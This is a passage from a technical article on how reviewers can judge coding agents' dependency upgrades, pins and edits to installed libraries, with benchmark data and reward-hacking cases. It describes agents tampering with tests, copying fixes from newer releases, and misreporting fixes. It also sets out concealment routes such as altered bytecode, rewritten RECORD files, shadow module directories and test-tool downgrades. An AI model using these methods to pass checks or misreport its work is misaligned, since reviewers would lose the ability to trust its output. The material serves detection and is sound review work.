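| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 70 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Copilot CLI | 88 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 84 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCode | 79 | 19 | 6 |
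| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Copilot CLI | 57 | 20 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Code | 57 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenCode | 53 | 70 | 7 |

The best configuration passed 100 tasks, or 49.3%. The paper's abstract gives an older figure of 104. There were 65 tasks that no configuration passed. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5, so current agents may well do better.

### Two upgrades that agents got wrong

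One Go task is to upgrade the library that the renoglaab project uses to communicate with GitLab, a code-hosting service. According to GitLab's release record, version 1.0.0 of the library, from November 2025, completed a move from the type `int` to `int64`, which is always 64 bits wide. Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, changed the code that calls the library but left in place a helper function that converted the identifiers back to `int`. The held-out test required a list of `int64` values, so it failed.

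Luo and colleagues treat this as an incomplete repair. But the migration guide they quote lets developers either adopt `int64` or convert the values to `int`, and the helper converted them. The agents' version probably worked on 64-bit machines, where Go's `int` is also 64 bits wide. The held-out test required the type the developers chose for their own project, which an agent had no sure way of guessing. I think the test rejected a defensible repair, and nothing suggests a hack.

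The other task upgrades TinkerPop in ArcadeDB, a database that supports TinkerPop's query language, Gremlin. The old test added 1 to the largest 64-bit integer and expected `Long.MAX_VALUE + 1`, which in Java wraps to a negative number. TinkerPop 3.8.0 raises an overflow error instead, and Apache TinkerPop lists the new number rules among the release's breaking changes. The developers changed the test to expect the error. Codex and Copilot CLI, again with GPT-5.5, added or altered a local version of a TinkerPop helper class to keep the old arithmetic, and failed the held-out test.

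If that local class worked as intended, the original overflow test would pass with both versions of TinkerPop, the same pattern that `int(raw) + 200` produces. Unlike the conversion in `kelvin`, which keeps a temperature correct, the class in ArcadeDB keeps a behaviour that the upgrade was supposed to replace. ArcadeDB's users write Gremlin queries and can expect them to follow Gremlin's current rules, so the new expected value was right, and an agent that protected the old one had misunderstood the upgrade.

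### What the failure labels can support

Of the 1,262 failed runs, 460 were labelled "incomplete migration", 397 produced wrong results after the upgrade, 361 were based on a wrong diagnosis, 154 were labelled "no upgrade attempted" and 71 were labelled "test tampering". A run could have several labels. Tampering meant decisively weakening or bypassing a test, so incidental edits did not count.

Two models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled each run independently, and GPT-6 Astra settled their disagreements. Before that step, the first two models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). That is high enough to show that incomplete work was much more common than tampering, but too low to put much weight on the difference between, say, 4 cases of tampering and 8.

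The 154 runs without an upgrade include every run that kept the old library or made no effective upgrade, whatever the reason, so the label doesn't show that the agent avoided the work. OpenCode accounts for 113 of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 70 in OpenCode and 7 on the same tasks in Claude Code, and a model's tendency to avoid the work would not explain so large a difference between harnesses. OpenCode also had the most timeouts with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Opus 4.8, so some runs may have ended before the agent reached the upgrade.

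The labels also don't cover the 768 runs that passed. Any successful hack would be among those runs, so the 71 cases show only how often tampering occurred in runs that failed.

### When tests cannot reveal a missing upgrade

The sensor project could not become a DepBench task. Suppose *m* installs NumPy 2, *c* changes the function to `int(raw) + 200`, and *t* keeps the expected value of 300. The project passes at the start, fails after the upgrade and passes after the repair, so it meets the first three conditions. It doesn't meet the fourth, which requires Ω(*b* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t*) to be a failure, because the repaired code also passes with NumPy 1.

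Many good repairs work with both the old and new versions of a library. According to NumPy's migration guide, developers can in most cases write code that works with both 1.x and 2.0. Library maintainers often want this because some of their users are still on the old version. DepBench leaves out upgrades repaired this way, which is reasonable for a benchmark that relies on tests, but a company that asks an agent to move its application to NumPy 2 still has to deal with them.

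For these upgrades, held-out tests that check only the application's behaviour cannot show whether the upgrade happened. An agent could add `int()`, leave NumPy 1.26.4 in the lockfile and pass every test. Even in DepBench, the fourth condition applies only to the developers' own repair, so an agent could pass under the formula if it kept the old TinkerPop and wrote its own code to raise the overflow error.

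The grader therefore has to check the version directly. The manifest is not enough, since a line such as `numpy>=1.24` accepts both. The check should ask the library that Python has loaded, in the environment where the grader runs the tests:

```python
import numpy as np

def test_numpy_version():
    assert np.lib.NumpyVersion(np.__version__) >= "2.0.0"

def test_numpy_type_rules():
    assert (np.uint8(1) + 2).dtype == np.uint8
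```

The first test checks the version number, using a comparison that NumPy's migration guide recommends. The second checks for behaviour that NumPy 1 does not have by default. This is useful because the version number is stored as text in a file, which an agent can edit.

Agents can make the same check themselves. Luo and colleagues wrote a short set of instructions, DepUpgrader, that tells an agent to confirm the target version, read the migration notes, search for remaining old calls, and then confirm the installed version. With these instructions, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 passed 115 tasks instead of 100, and Codex passed 105 instead of 99. The results don't show how much of the gain came from checking the version.

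The version check cannot replace the original test. If an agent installs NumPy 2 and changes the expected temperature to 44, both checks above pass, and only the restored `test_kelvin` exposes the fault.

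## Judging a downgrade or a pin

Going back to an older version of a library leaves the project's code as it was, so the test results alone can't show whether the choice was reasonable. A reviewer has to compare it with the alternatives. Suppose version 4.16 of `tablekit`, a made-up library, came out last night, and a project's tests now fail with it but pass with 4.15. A developer or an agent can respond in five ways:

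| Response | What changes | In an application | In a library that others install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude one release | `tablekit!=4.16` | Lets in 4.17 as soon as it appears, whether or not it works | Restricts users least |
| Set an upper bound | `tablekit<4.16` | Keeps working until someone needs a newer release | Clashes with any library that needs 4.16 or later |
| Pin | `tablekit==4.15` | Gives everyone the same version but shuts out later fixes | Clashes with any library that needs another version |
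| Regenerate the lockfile | Exact versions of many libraries | Can bring in a set that works together, but changes a lot at once | Repairs only the developers' own installations |
| Adapt the code | The call that fails | Lasts longest and usually takes the most work | Can let users keep either version |

The right fix depends on why 4.16 fails. If its developers introduced a bug, they will probably fix it in 4.17, and excluding 4.16 is enough. If they removed a function on purpose, as Werkzeug's developers did with `url_quote`, 4.17 won't have it either, so excluding 4.16 works only until that release. In that case, the project needs an upper bound or code that doesn't use the function.

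An application's developers control every version in its environment, but a library has to share an environment with libraries its developers don't know about. A library's lockfile doesn't help its users, because pip reads the version ranges in the library's published metadata and ignores the lockfile in its repository.

The developers of `packaging`, a library that many Python tools use to compare version numbers, tried several of these responses in 2021. `packaging` relied on another library, pyparsing, and pyparsing 3 changed the wording of an error message that one of `packaging`'s tests checked. Version 21.1 of `packaging`, released on 29 October, excluded pyparsing 3, according to the *Changelog* (2026) of the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains `packaging`. A proposal on PyPA's GitHub page would have removed that restriction and let the test accept either message. Accepting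 either weakens the test slightly, but the wording came from pyparsing, and users of `packaging` need the error much more than its exact words. On 17 November, version 21.3 narrowed the restriction to only pyparsing 3.0.5, which had removed an internal method that `packaging` called. A year later the developers replaced pyparsing with their own parser.

### The dispute over upper bounds

People disagree about upper bounds that developers add in advance, such as `tablekit<5` before version 5 exists, but few object to a bound added after a release has broken something.

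The argument for upper bounds is that nobody can test a package against versions that don't exist yet. In *Why upper bounds in Project.toml?*, a discussion among users of the programming language Julia, one user says that a bound declares compatibility with certain versions because it is "impossible to know" that a package will work with all later ones. Poetry's *FAQ*, which covers a tool for managing Python dependencies, adds a practical reason: developers cannot change the requirements of a release they have already published. If a later version of `tablekit` breaks that release, they can publish a new one, but the old one stays broken.

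The main argument against upper bounds is that those set by different libraries can conflict. *Why PVP doesn't work* (2013), a blog post about packages in the language Haskell, describes one package that requires version 0.4 of a library called containers and another that requires 0.5. Each package works alone, but an application can't use them together because no version of containers satisfies both. Lower bounds don't conflict in this way, since the newest release can satisfy all of them. The problem is just as serious in Python, where an environment holds one version of each library. npm, the package manager for JavaScript, can often avoid it by installing a separate copy for each package that needs one.

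A set of versions that satisfies every lower bound may still fail when the program runs. An upper bound makes the installer reject any version above it, including versions that would have worked. This is worthwhile if the failure would be silent, such as a sensor reading that comes out 256 degrees too low. The bound prevents much less harm if the program would stop with a clear error about a missing function.

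Users can also correct a missing bound more easily than an unnecessary one. If `tablekit` 5 breaks a library, the library's users can add `tablekit<5` to their own manifests. If the library's published metadata contains `tablekit<5` but version 5 would have worked, they normally have to wait for a new release of the library. For this reason, Poetry suggests avoiding upper bounds in a library unless its developers already know the next version will break it, but says a bound may be worthwhile in an application.

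An installer can bypass a version bound by choosing an older release of the library that set it. Suppose version 2.1 of a library called `reportgen` accepts any version of `tablekit`, and version 2.2 adds the bound `tablekit<4.16` because 4.16 breaks `reportgen`. If another library in the environment needs `tablekit` 4.16, pip may install `reportgen` 2.1, which lacks the bound but also breaks with 4.16.

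NumPy's *For downstream package authors* says that most libraries that use NumPy need no upper bound, because NumPy's developers take care to preserve compatibility. An older copy of NumPy's advice makes an exception for teams that release often, use much of NumPy and worry about changes. They can set a bound at least three minor versions ahead, which today would mean `numpy<2.8` for a project developed with NumPy 2.5. This gives them time to test each NumPy release before the bound excludes it.

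For Python libraries, the case against setting version bounds in advance seems stronger, mostly because a library's users can't remove them. The dispute matters less for applications, since a lockfile already fixes the versions until someone regenerates it. An agent with a failing test can find out which releases work, which puts it in a better position than either side assumes.

### How human developers downgrade

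People also downgrade dependencies to get failing tests to pass. Cogo, Oliva and Hassan (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Dependency Downgrades in the npm Ecosystem*, collected the release histories of 461,548 JavaScript packages from December 2010 to July 2017. For each release, they worked out which version of every dependency npm would have installed on its release day, and counted a downgrade if that version was lower than for the previous release. Maintainers often release an old and a new series of a package side by side, and a fix to the old series could then have looked like a downgrade. To avoid this, the researchers compared each release with the previous one in the same series where there was one.

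Researchers found 19,651 downgrades in 10,967 releases. These are counts, not a rate per release, so a reviewer can't use them to estimate how often to expect a downgrade. About half of the downgrades involved libraries that a package needs to run, and the rest involved development tools such as test frameworks.

To find the reasons, they read the commit messages, release notes and discussions for a random sample of 371 of these releases. Some downgrades were reactions to a problem:

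- A defect in the library. One developer downgraded the test runner Karma with the message "lock dependencies so specs run" ("specs" are tests).
- An unwanted change in behaviour. The blogging platform Ghost went back to version 2.1.1 of a database library because a later version handled character sets differently.
- An incompatibility, either between two libraries or with the installed version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. One package returned to jQuery 2 because jQuery UI needed it.

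Developers made other downgrades to avoid surprises from future releases. Some of these were probably accidental. If the newest release is 2.0.1 and a developer pins the library by shortening `>=2.0.0` to `2.0.0`, the installed version drops to 2.0.0, which the developer may not have intended.

In 49% of downgrades, developers replaced a range with an exact version, and in 68% of those they deleted the range operator and kept the number. Cogo and colleagues therefore advise developers to look for the latest working version before they pin. They also classed 13% of downgrades as going back further than necessary, as when a package moves from 1.1.1 to 1.1.2 of a library and then back to 1.0.0. This measure uses only version numbers, so some of these developers may have had good reasons for going back that far.

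Of the releases that contained any downgrade, 75.5% lowered only one library. The median time from the update to the downgrade was 34.8 days, and only 5.6% of downgrades came within a day. When developers had chosen the update themselves, 37.1% came within a day, compared with 3.8% when npm had picked up the new version automatically. The researchers suspect that people find the cause sooner when they know which library changed.

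An agent that pins one library after a failure is therefore doing something ordinary, even if the pin is broader than necessary. The comparison has limits, because npm didn't create lockfiles by default until May 2017. Before then, many developers pinned versions in the manifest to get the repeatable installations that a lockfile now provides.

### Finding the release that broke the build

Often nobody knows which release caused a test failure. Suppose an application's lockfile held `tablekit` at 4.0 for two years. Someone regenerates the lockfile, the version jumps to 4.16, and a test that passed on 4.0 now fails. The first faulty release could be any of the 16 from 4.1 to 4.16.

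Testing the middle release halves the number of candidates. If it passes, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault was already there. Four runs are enough, because 16 halves to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. In general *n* candidates need log₂ *n* runs, rounded up, so even 100 releases need only seven. Each run looks like this:

```
python3.12 -m venv /tmp/try
/tmp/try/bin/python -m pip install -r locked.txt
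/tmp/try/bin/python -m pip install --no-deps tablekit==4.8
/tmp/try/bin/python -m pytest tests/test_report.py
```

The file `locked.txt` lists the exact versions from the old lockfile, and `--no-deps` prevents pip from changing any library except `tablekit`. Each run needs a fresh environment. Suppose the results are these:

| Run | Release tested | Result | Releases that could be the first to fail |
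|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | Pass | 4.9 to 4.16 |
| 2 | 4.12 | Pass | 4.13 to 4.16 |
| 3 | 4.14 | Pass | 4.15 and 4.16 |
| 4 | 4.15 | Pass | 4.16 |

Stepping back one release at a time would have been quicker here, but it would have taken 15 runs if the fault had first appeared in 4.1.

The result supports a narrow change to the manifest:

```
tablekit>=4.0,!=4.16    # 4.16 drops the last row; 4.15 works
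```

An agent that writes `tablekit==4.0` instead also gets the test to pass, but this rules out 15 later releases, four of which have just passed it. The search isn't enough to choose between `!=4.16` and `<4.16`, so the agent also has to read the release notes or the library's bug reports to find out whether the change was a mistake.

Suppose instead that 4.8 passes and then 4.12, 4.10 and 4.9 all fail. The fault first appeared in 4.9. Excluding only 4.9 wouldn't help, because pip would install 4.16, which also fails. Unless the code can be adapted, the narrowest simple fix is an upper bound of `<4.9`.

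The search always ends with two neighbouring releases, one that passes and one that fails, but it can miss other faulty releases if the fault disappeared and later returned. A run should count as a failure only if it shows the original error. If an old release fails because it can't run on Python 3.12, the agent can't tell whether that release has the fault and should test a neighbouring one.

### Signs of a hack

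The strongest sign of a bad downgrade or pin is that it rules out the version the task asked for. If the request was to support `tablekit` 4.16, then `tablekit<4.16` fails the request. An agent can get the same result less visibly by editing only the lockfile, or by pinning another library that doesn't accept 4.16. A reviewer who searches the diff for `tablekit` may miss the second method, so it is safer to install the project and check which version Python loads.

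A pin that is broader than the fault is much weaker evidence, because people often do the same. The reviewer can test the next release outside the pin and, if it works, ask for a narrower pin. Broad pins still have a downside. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* that when adding or updating dependencies, agents chose versions with publicly known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. Fixing those vulnerabilities required a major upgrade for 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable choices, against 12.9% of people's. The agents and people may have had different tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

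A version change in a seemingly unrelated package is also suspicious. Regenerating a lockfile can change dozens of versions for legitimate reasons, so the reviewer should undo only the suspicious change and rerun the tests. If the failure returns, the package was related. Reviewers should take particular care with test tools. Since version 8.4, pytest has failed asynchronous tests when no installed plugin can run them, whereas earlier versions skipped them with a warning. An agent that downgrades to pytest 8.3 can turn those failures into skips without editing a test, and the reviewer will notice only by comparing how many tests ran before and after the change.

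Finally, the agent's stated reason may not match the error. If the log shows a missing function in `tablekit` and the agent pins `requests` "to fix a network problem", the explanation is wrong even if the tests pass. A specific reason is easy to check. If the comment about the dropped row is right, a short script will lose a row with 4.16 and keep it with 4.15. A vague reason is harder to check but isn't in itself a sign of a hack. People also write vague reasons, such as a commit message in the npm study that reads only "Package version modification for compatibility."

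Old versions can also come from a model's training data. KTH's CHAINS project (2026) tested this with yul, a small program that checks the exact pins Claude Code writes and blocks outdated ones. The researchers gave Claude Code 20 small tasks, mostly starting new projects, and ran each once with yul and once without. Yul blocked outdated pins in nine of the tasks. In one, the agent had pinned `requests` to 2.32.3 when 2.34.2 was current. The agent was repeating versions from its training data rather than getting around a test, since nothing had failed in these projects.

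Yul does not check ranges, and at least three of the ranges in the experiment were out of date. KTH's CHAINS project notes that `pandas>=2.2,<3` excluded the current version, 3.0.5, and that the range for React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces, excluded version 19 when 19.2.8 was current. The researchers treat `numpy>=1.26,<2.0` as harmless, but NumPy 2.5.0 had been out for five weeks by then. If an agent writes `numpy<2` in a new manifest before it has run any tests, the most likely explanation is that its knowledge is out of date. If it adds the same line right after a failure with NumPy 2, it should give a reason.

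### Copying the fix from a newer release

An agent can also misuse a newer version. If its task is to fix a bug in a library's own code, and the library's developers have already fixed that bug in a later release, the agent can install the release and copy the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* gives five examples from repair tasks built on well-known Python projects:

| Project | Bug to repair | What the agent did |
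|---|---|---|
| pytest | Imports of `conftest.py`, a file of shared test settings, failed on Windows because pytest lowercased the path | Installed pytest 5.4.3 and read its source |
| Sphinx | The documentation of a class showed a return type that did not belong there | Listed the newer releases of Sphinx |
| Astropy | Removing a required column from a time series gave a misleading error | Downloaded the project's current file from GitHub |
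| Matplotlib | Clearing a plot brought back hidden labels on shared axes | Downloaded the latest repository and read the relevant file |
| Django | A form field with several parts ignored which parts were required | Read the change history of the bug report |

In the pytest case, the agent first wrote that it would check the changelog or GitHub "to see if there's a more recent fix". Then it ran `pip install pytest==5.4.3` and opened the installed files.

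The Sphinx agent had only run `pip index versions sphinx`, which lists releases without downloading any code. The agent had written that the bug was "likely fixed in later versions", and the report calls the command a precursor to copying. But an agent could run the same command to choose a sensible version range, so the command alone shouldn't count as a hack.

A copied patch may be correct, and a user with the same pytest bug would probably be glad of it. The best advice for that user might be to upgrade to 5.4.3. But the tasks in the report use old bugs to estimate how well a model would repair new ones, which have no published fix. Suppose a model repairs 40 out of 100 bugs without copying and copies the fixes for another 30. It scores 70, but it would repair only about 40 out of 100 new bugs of the same difficulty. A second model that repairs 55 and copies nothing would be the better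 choice for new bugs, even though it scores lower on the test.

Installing the newer release can also make the tests run on that release instead of the agent's patched code. Developers often install a library they are working on in editable mode, which makes Python load it from the repository. `pip install pytest==5.4.3` replaces the editable install with the published release, and the tests may then pass even if the agent's patch does nothing. A reviewer can rule this out by installing the patched repository in a clean environment and running the tests there.

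Reading the source of other libraries is a different case. An agent repairing an application that uses pytest may need to know how pytest behaves, and pytest's source does not contain the application's fix. The judgment depends on whether the agent consulted a later version of the code it was supposed to repair, which may already be on the machine. Before training, the MiMo developers used a separate agent to look for leaked solutions, including in preinstalled copies of the project under repair, and it found many routes to those solutions that they had missed. They also blocked access to other package versions.

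In training, copying does further damage because the reward makes it more likely on the next task. The MiMo developers give a confirmed copy a reward of 0, even if it passes the tests. For most of their coding tasks, they compare attempts within a group. An attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its steps, is its reward minus the group's average:

```
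advantage = reward - average reward of the group
```

Take a group of 16 attempts in which eight pass, and suppose four of those copied the fix. Without the correction the average is 8/16 = 0.5, and all eight passes get an advantage of +0.5. With it, the average falls to 4/16 = 0.25. The four honest passes get +0.75, while the four copies get −0.25, the same as the failures. Training now discourages copying instead of rewarding it. (The developers then adjust the advantages again for the quality of the patches.)

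The share of attempts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the final training of both MiMo models. That figure includes only hacks the grading model recognised, so the true share could be higher. The developers had also closed every leak their search agent could find, which left the models few chances to copy. The low figure is good evidence that the cleaned-up tasks were hard to cheat on, but weaker evidence of what the same models would do with open access to newer releases.

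## Judging edits to installed library files

A downgrade changes a library's version number, which a reviewer can look up. If an agent instead edits the installed copy, the tests run on code that nobody else has, while the version number, manifest and lockfile stay the same.

### The same task in two environments

Suppose a project's monthly report has lost its last row, and the user asks an agent to fix it. The project uses version 4.16 of `tablekit`, the made-up library that drops the last row of a table. The agent traces the fault to this line in the library's `reader.py`:

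```python
rows = lines[1:-1]
```

The line should skip only the heading, but it also skips the last row. The agent corrects it in place:

```
sed -i 's/lines\[1:-1\]/lines[1:]/' .venv/lib/python3.12/site-packages/tablekit/reader.py
```

The next program that imports `tablekit` loads the corrected file, and the test passes. (A program that was already running keeps the old code until someone restarts it.) A colleague then copies the repository to another machine, installs the libraries in its manifest and runs the same test:

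| Where the test runs | `reader.py` | Result | `git diff` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's container, before the edit | Original | Fails | Empty |
| Agent's container, after the edit | Edited | Passes | Empty |
| Clean environment | Original | Fails | Empty |
| Agent's container, after a forced reinstall of 4.16 | Original | Fails | Empty |

A grader that reuses the agent's container records a pass here, although nobody else will receive the correction.

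The edit can also last long enough to mislead people. An ordinary `pip install tablekit==4.16` leaves it in place, because pip finds that version already installed. The report may therefore work on one machine for months, then lose its last row again when someone rebuilds the environment.

### Diagnosis or repair

Editing an installed library is a good way to investigate a failure. An agent might add a temporary `print` to `reader.py` and find that the function receives 13 lines, one of them a heading, but returns only 11 rows. It might then correct the slice to confirm the cause. If the test passes, the agent knows the fault is in `tablekit` and has a tested correction to send to the library's developers.

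After that, an honest agent restores the library:

```
python -m pip install --force-reinstall --no-deps tablekit==4.16
```

After restoring the library files, the agent makes a repair that others will receive, such as `tablekit!=4.16` in the manifest, and runs the tests again. A reviewer should look for that order in the trajectory. If the last test run came before the files were restored, the pass still depends on the edit. Even a forgotten `print` is a reason to rerun the tests, though it is probably harmless.

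If the agent leaves the edit in place and writes "Fixed the missing row in the monthly report", it has reported a fix that is not in the work it delivers. A message such as "I corrected your local copy of `tablekit`, and reinstalling it will undo this" is honest, and the local fix may be all the user needs if the report is due that afternoon.

### Making a library patch last

Sometimes a project really does need a changed library, for example because the developers have not yet released a correction. There are several ways to make the change part of the deliverable:

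| Method | Where the change is | What a reviewer should find beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream fix | A new release of the library | A link to the accepted change, and a manifest that excludes the faulty release |
| Fork, a separate copy of the library's repository | The fork, which the manifest names | An exact commit, a short diff from the original release, and someone responsible for updates |
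| patch-package, for JavaScript | A patch file in the project | The command that applies it, and a lockfile with the matching version |
| `[patch]` section in Cargo, for Rust | `Cargo.toml`, which points to the replacement | A lockfile that shows Cargo using the replacement |
| `replace` directive in Go | `go.mod`, which points to the replacement | A published version or a directory inside the repository |
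| Linux distribution patch | The distribution's source package | A description, the patch's origin, and a link to the upstream bug |

An upstream fix is usually best, because every user of the library gets it and the project has nothing extra to maintain. But it can take weeks, so the agent may need a temporary workaround, with a comment on when to remove it.

For a fork, the line in a Python manifest could look like this, with the full commit hash at the end:

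```
tablekit @ git+https://github.com/example/tablekit@<commit>
```

A branch name would also work there, but the branch's code could change after the review. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Recording installed projects*, an installer must write a `direct_url.json` file when it installs from an address like this one, but must not do so when the request contains only a name and version. A reviewer can use this file to confirm where the installed copy came from. The Python Package Index does not accept libraries whose requirements contain such addresses, so this method mainly suits applications.

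patch-package starts from the same edit that causes the trouble in Python. The instructions in npm's *patch-package* tell a developer to edit the library under `node_modules`, where JavaScript projects keep their installed libraries, and then run two commands:

```
npx patch-package some-package
git add patches/some-package+3.14.15.patch
```

The first command saves the edit as a patch file with the library's version in its name. The second adds the file to the project's next commit. A `postinstall` script in the project's `package.json` reapplies the patch after installation, so the reviewer needs to see both the script and the patch. The installer Yarn runs the script after `yarn add` but not after `yarn remove`, according to Socket's copy of the instructions for an older version. npm skips it during installs with `--ignore-scripts`. In either case, the original fault can return.

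Cargo and Go apply a replacement only when building the project that declares it. Suppose a Go library called `reportgen` needs a patched `tablekit` and has a `replace` directive for it. The library's own tests pass, but an application that uses `reportgen` gets the original `tablekit`, because Go ignores `replace` directives in dependencies. Cargo ignores `[patch]` sections in dependencies too. A library can therefore pass every test in a clean checkout while its users still have the fault. To check for the fault, the reviewer has to build and run a small application that depends on the library.

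A `replace` directive can also point to a folder such as `../tablekit`, which may exist only on the agent's machine. The build then fails on other machines with a clear error, so this does less damage than a patch that silently goes missing.

Distributions such as Debian keep their changes to a library as separate patch files and apply them when they build the package, so everyone who installs the distribution's version gets the patches. A virtual environment normally ignores that version and uses whatever pip installs, so a test can pass with Debian's library and fail in the virtual environment on the same computer.

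A patch made with any of these methods can still be a bad one. An agent could use patch-package to stop a library from reporting errors, and the patch would be applied in every installation. But the patch would appear in the diff, where a reviewer can read it and ask what the test still checks.

### Checking files against RECORD

When pip installs a Python library, it writes a file called `RECORD` that lists the installed files. The Python Packaging User Guide gives this line as part of an example, for the code formatter Black:

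```
black.py,sha256=45IF72OgNfF8WpeNHnxV2QGfbCLubV5Xjl55cI65kYs,140161
```

The three parts are the file's path, a hash of its contents and its size in bytes. If an agent changes one character of `black.py`, the file's hash no longer matches the recorded one.

pip has no command for this comparison. The similar-sounding command in PyPA's *pip check* tests only whether the installed versions are compatible with one another, so it reports no problem after the edit to `tablekit`. *The missing `pip integrity` command*, a script on GitHub, compares the hashes and skips files that have none. This shorter version also prints the files it could not check:

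```python
import base64, hashlib
from importlib.metadata import files

for f in files("tablekit"):
    if f.hash is None:
        print("no hash:", f)
        continue
    digest = hashlib.new(f.hash.mode, f.read_binary()).digest()
    found = base64.urlsafe_b64encode(digest).rstrip(b"=").decode()
    if found != f.hash.value:
        print("changed:", f)
```

It would print `changed: tablekit/reader.py` and take a second or so. But it can miss changes in several ways.

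Hash checks can miss changes to compiled bytecode. Python saves a compiled form of each module in `__pycache__` and normally loads it if the source file's modification time and size still match those stored with it. According to the Python Packaging User Guide, the `RECORD` entries for these `.pyc` files commonly have no hash, and installers may omit the entries altogether. An agent could therefore alter the bytecode and leave `reader.py` untouched, and every available hash would still match. This takes more effort than editing the source, so it would be strong evidence of concealment. Deleting the `__pycache__` directories before running the tests removes the altered bytecode and makes Python recompile the source.

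The script also ignores files that `RECORD` does not list. If an agent adds a directory `reader` containing an `__init__.py` beside `reader.py`, Python loads the directory instead of the original module, yet all the recorded hashes still match. A thorough check therefore also looks for unlisted files on disk.

The agent can also rewrite `RECORD`. When another developer raised this problem on a Python mailing list, Kluyver replied in *Removing wheel signing features from the wheel library* (2018) that the hashes are "a foundation for building security systems, not a security system in themselves". To rely on the hashes, a reviewer needs a copy of `RECORD` from a source the agent could not change, such as a fresh download of the release.

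Something other than the agent can cause a mismatch. Some packages store cache files among their own modules, although the Python Packaging User Guide strongly discourages this and advises that only installers change `site-packages`. Linux distributions may deliberately remove `RECORD` to keep pip from changing their packages, and then the script has nothing to compare the files against.

### Reinstalling and comparing images

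Reinstalling the library and rerunning the tests shows whether the pass depended on an edit. With pip, the forced reinstall above replaces `reader.py` and clears its old bytecode. It does not remove files that aren't listed in `RECORD`, so the extra `reader` directory stays and Python keeps loading it. Installing the library in a new environment avoids this.

Astral's installer, uv, needs more care. According to the company's *Caching*, uv links files from a shared cache into each environment when both are on the same file system. On some systems these are hard links, which are two names for one file on disk. If an agent's editor writes directly to that file, the change appears in the cache and in every other project that links to it, and uv may later reinstall the edited version. The `sed` command above creates a new file, so it affects only one environment. Astral suggests running `uv cache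 clean` for the package before reinstalling it.

Rebuilding an environment works only if the instructions for it are complete. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), an agent that prepares a project for testing has to submit its installation steps as a list, and it is warned that the list will run again in a fresh container with none of its changes. The agent can legitimately keep a necessary change by adding the command to the list, where a reviewer can read it.

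Many agents work in containers, each of which starts from an image, a saved copy of a file system. The command `docker diff` lists every path added, deleted or changed since the container was created, according to Docker. The list contains no file contents and can be full of harmless entries. Docker's example, a container running the web server nginx, has 19 entries for devices, temporary directories and logs. To see what changed in the libraries, a reviewer can copy them out of both the agent's container and an unused one:

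```
docker create --name original project-image
docker cp original:/usr/local/lib/python3.12/site-packages /tmp/before
docker cp agent-run:/usr/local/lib/python3.12/site-packages /tmp/after
diff -r -x __pycache__ /tmp/before /tmp/after
```

The last command prints the changed lines. The option `-x __pycache__` leaves out bytecode because Python often regenerates it. The reviewer would therefore miss any altered bytecode. `docker diff` omits folders mounted from the host computer. If the repository is mounted that way and contains `.venv`, `docker diff` will show none of the agent's edits to the libraries.

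Assuming the test depends on the edit unless the table says otherwise, the checks reveal the following:

| Change | RECORD hashes | Reinstall with pip and rerun | New environment and rerun | `docker diff` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited `reader.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited `reader.py` and a matching `RECORD` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altered bytecode only | Usually no | Yes | Yes | Yes, among other bytecode |
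| New `reader` directory | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit that no test depends on | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Edited `reader.py` in a mounted folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For most reviews, running the tests in a new environment is the best first check, because it tests what users will receive. If the tests fail there, the reviewer can use the hashes or the image to find out why. The failure might have an innocent cause, such as a missing system package.

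A pass in a new environment shows only that the code does what the tests check. *RepoRescue* (2026), a study of agents that repair old repositories, therefore added more checks for unmaintained Python projects that had stopped working on Python 3.13. After the original tests passed, the researchers installed the repaired package in a clean virtual environment and ran scripts that used it in realistic ways. Each script called code near the original failure and checked a returned value, an exception or another visible effect. If a maintained package used the repaired one, the researchers tested the two together.

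### The PyPy case: copied files in a repository

Library files can also be out of bounds when they are in the repository. PyPy is an alternative to CPython, the standard program for running Python code. In March 2026 a PyPy maintainer described on the project's blog how Claude, Anthropic's model, had helped repair failing tests for Python 3.11. Most failures were edge cases, such as error messages that differed from CPython's. The maintainer pasted complete test failures into Claude Code and let it work on a copy of the repository.

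One failure involved `ctypes`, the standard-library module that lets Python programs call C code. PyPy lacked a check on the number of arguments. Claude first proposed changing the `ctypes` code in the `lib-python` directory, but the maintainer told it not to touch those files because they are "copied verbatim from CPython" and any change to them needs a very good reason.

An edit there would have appeared in the diff and reached PyPy's users, but the repair still belonged elsewhere. CPython runs the same files and behaves as the tests expect, so the difference most likely comes from PyPy's underlying code. Changing the copied file could make the test pass without correcting that code. It would also leave PyPy with its own modified copy of a CPython file. The next time the maintainers copied in a newer version, they would have to notice the edit and reapply it, or the new file would overwrite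 it, much as reinstalling a package overwrites an edit in `site-packages`.

Claude took the better route in its later repairs. When an array displayed incorrectly, Claude traced the failure to an exception in the function `newmemoryview` and corrected PyPy's underlying implementation. It then fixed a related edge case in Python code.

The maintainer seems to have stated the rule only after Claude proposed the change, so Claude did not disobey it. A newcomer to the project could have made the same suggestion. The account is short and covers one maintainer's work over about a day, so it can't show how often agents do this, but it shows why a reviewer needs to know where files came from. Many projects keep copies of other people's libraries in folders such as `vendor` or `third_party`, and a change to one of these copies should come with a reason and a record of how it differs from the original.

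The maintainer had also put Claude in a sandbox that made a separate checkout of CPython read-only but left the whole PyPy repository writable. This protected the rest of the computer but not `lib-python`, which the same tool could have made read-only too.

### When the installed package is the project under repair

If the user asks the agent to fix a bug in `tablekit` itself, `tablekit` is both the project and an installed package. Whether a change counts as an edit to an installed library file depends on how the developers installed `tablekit`.

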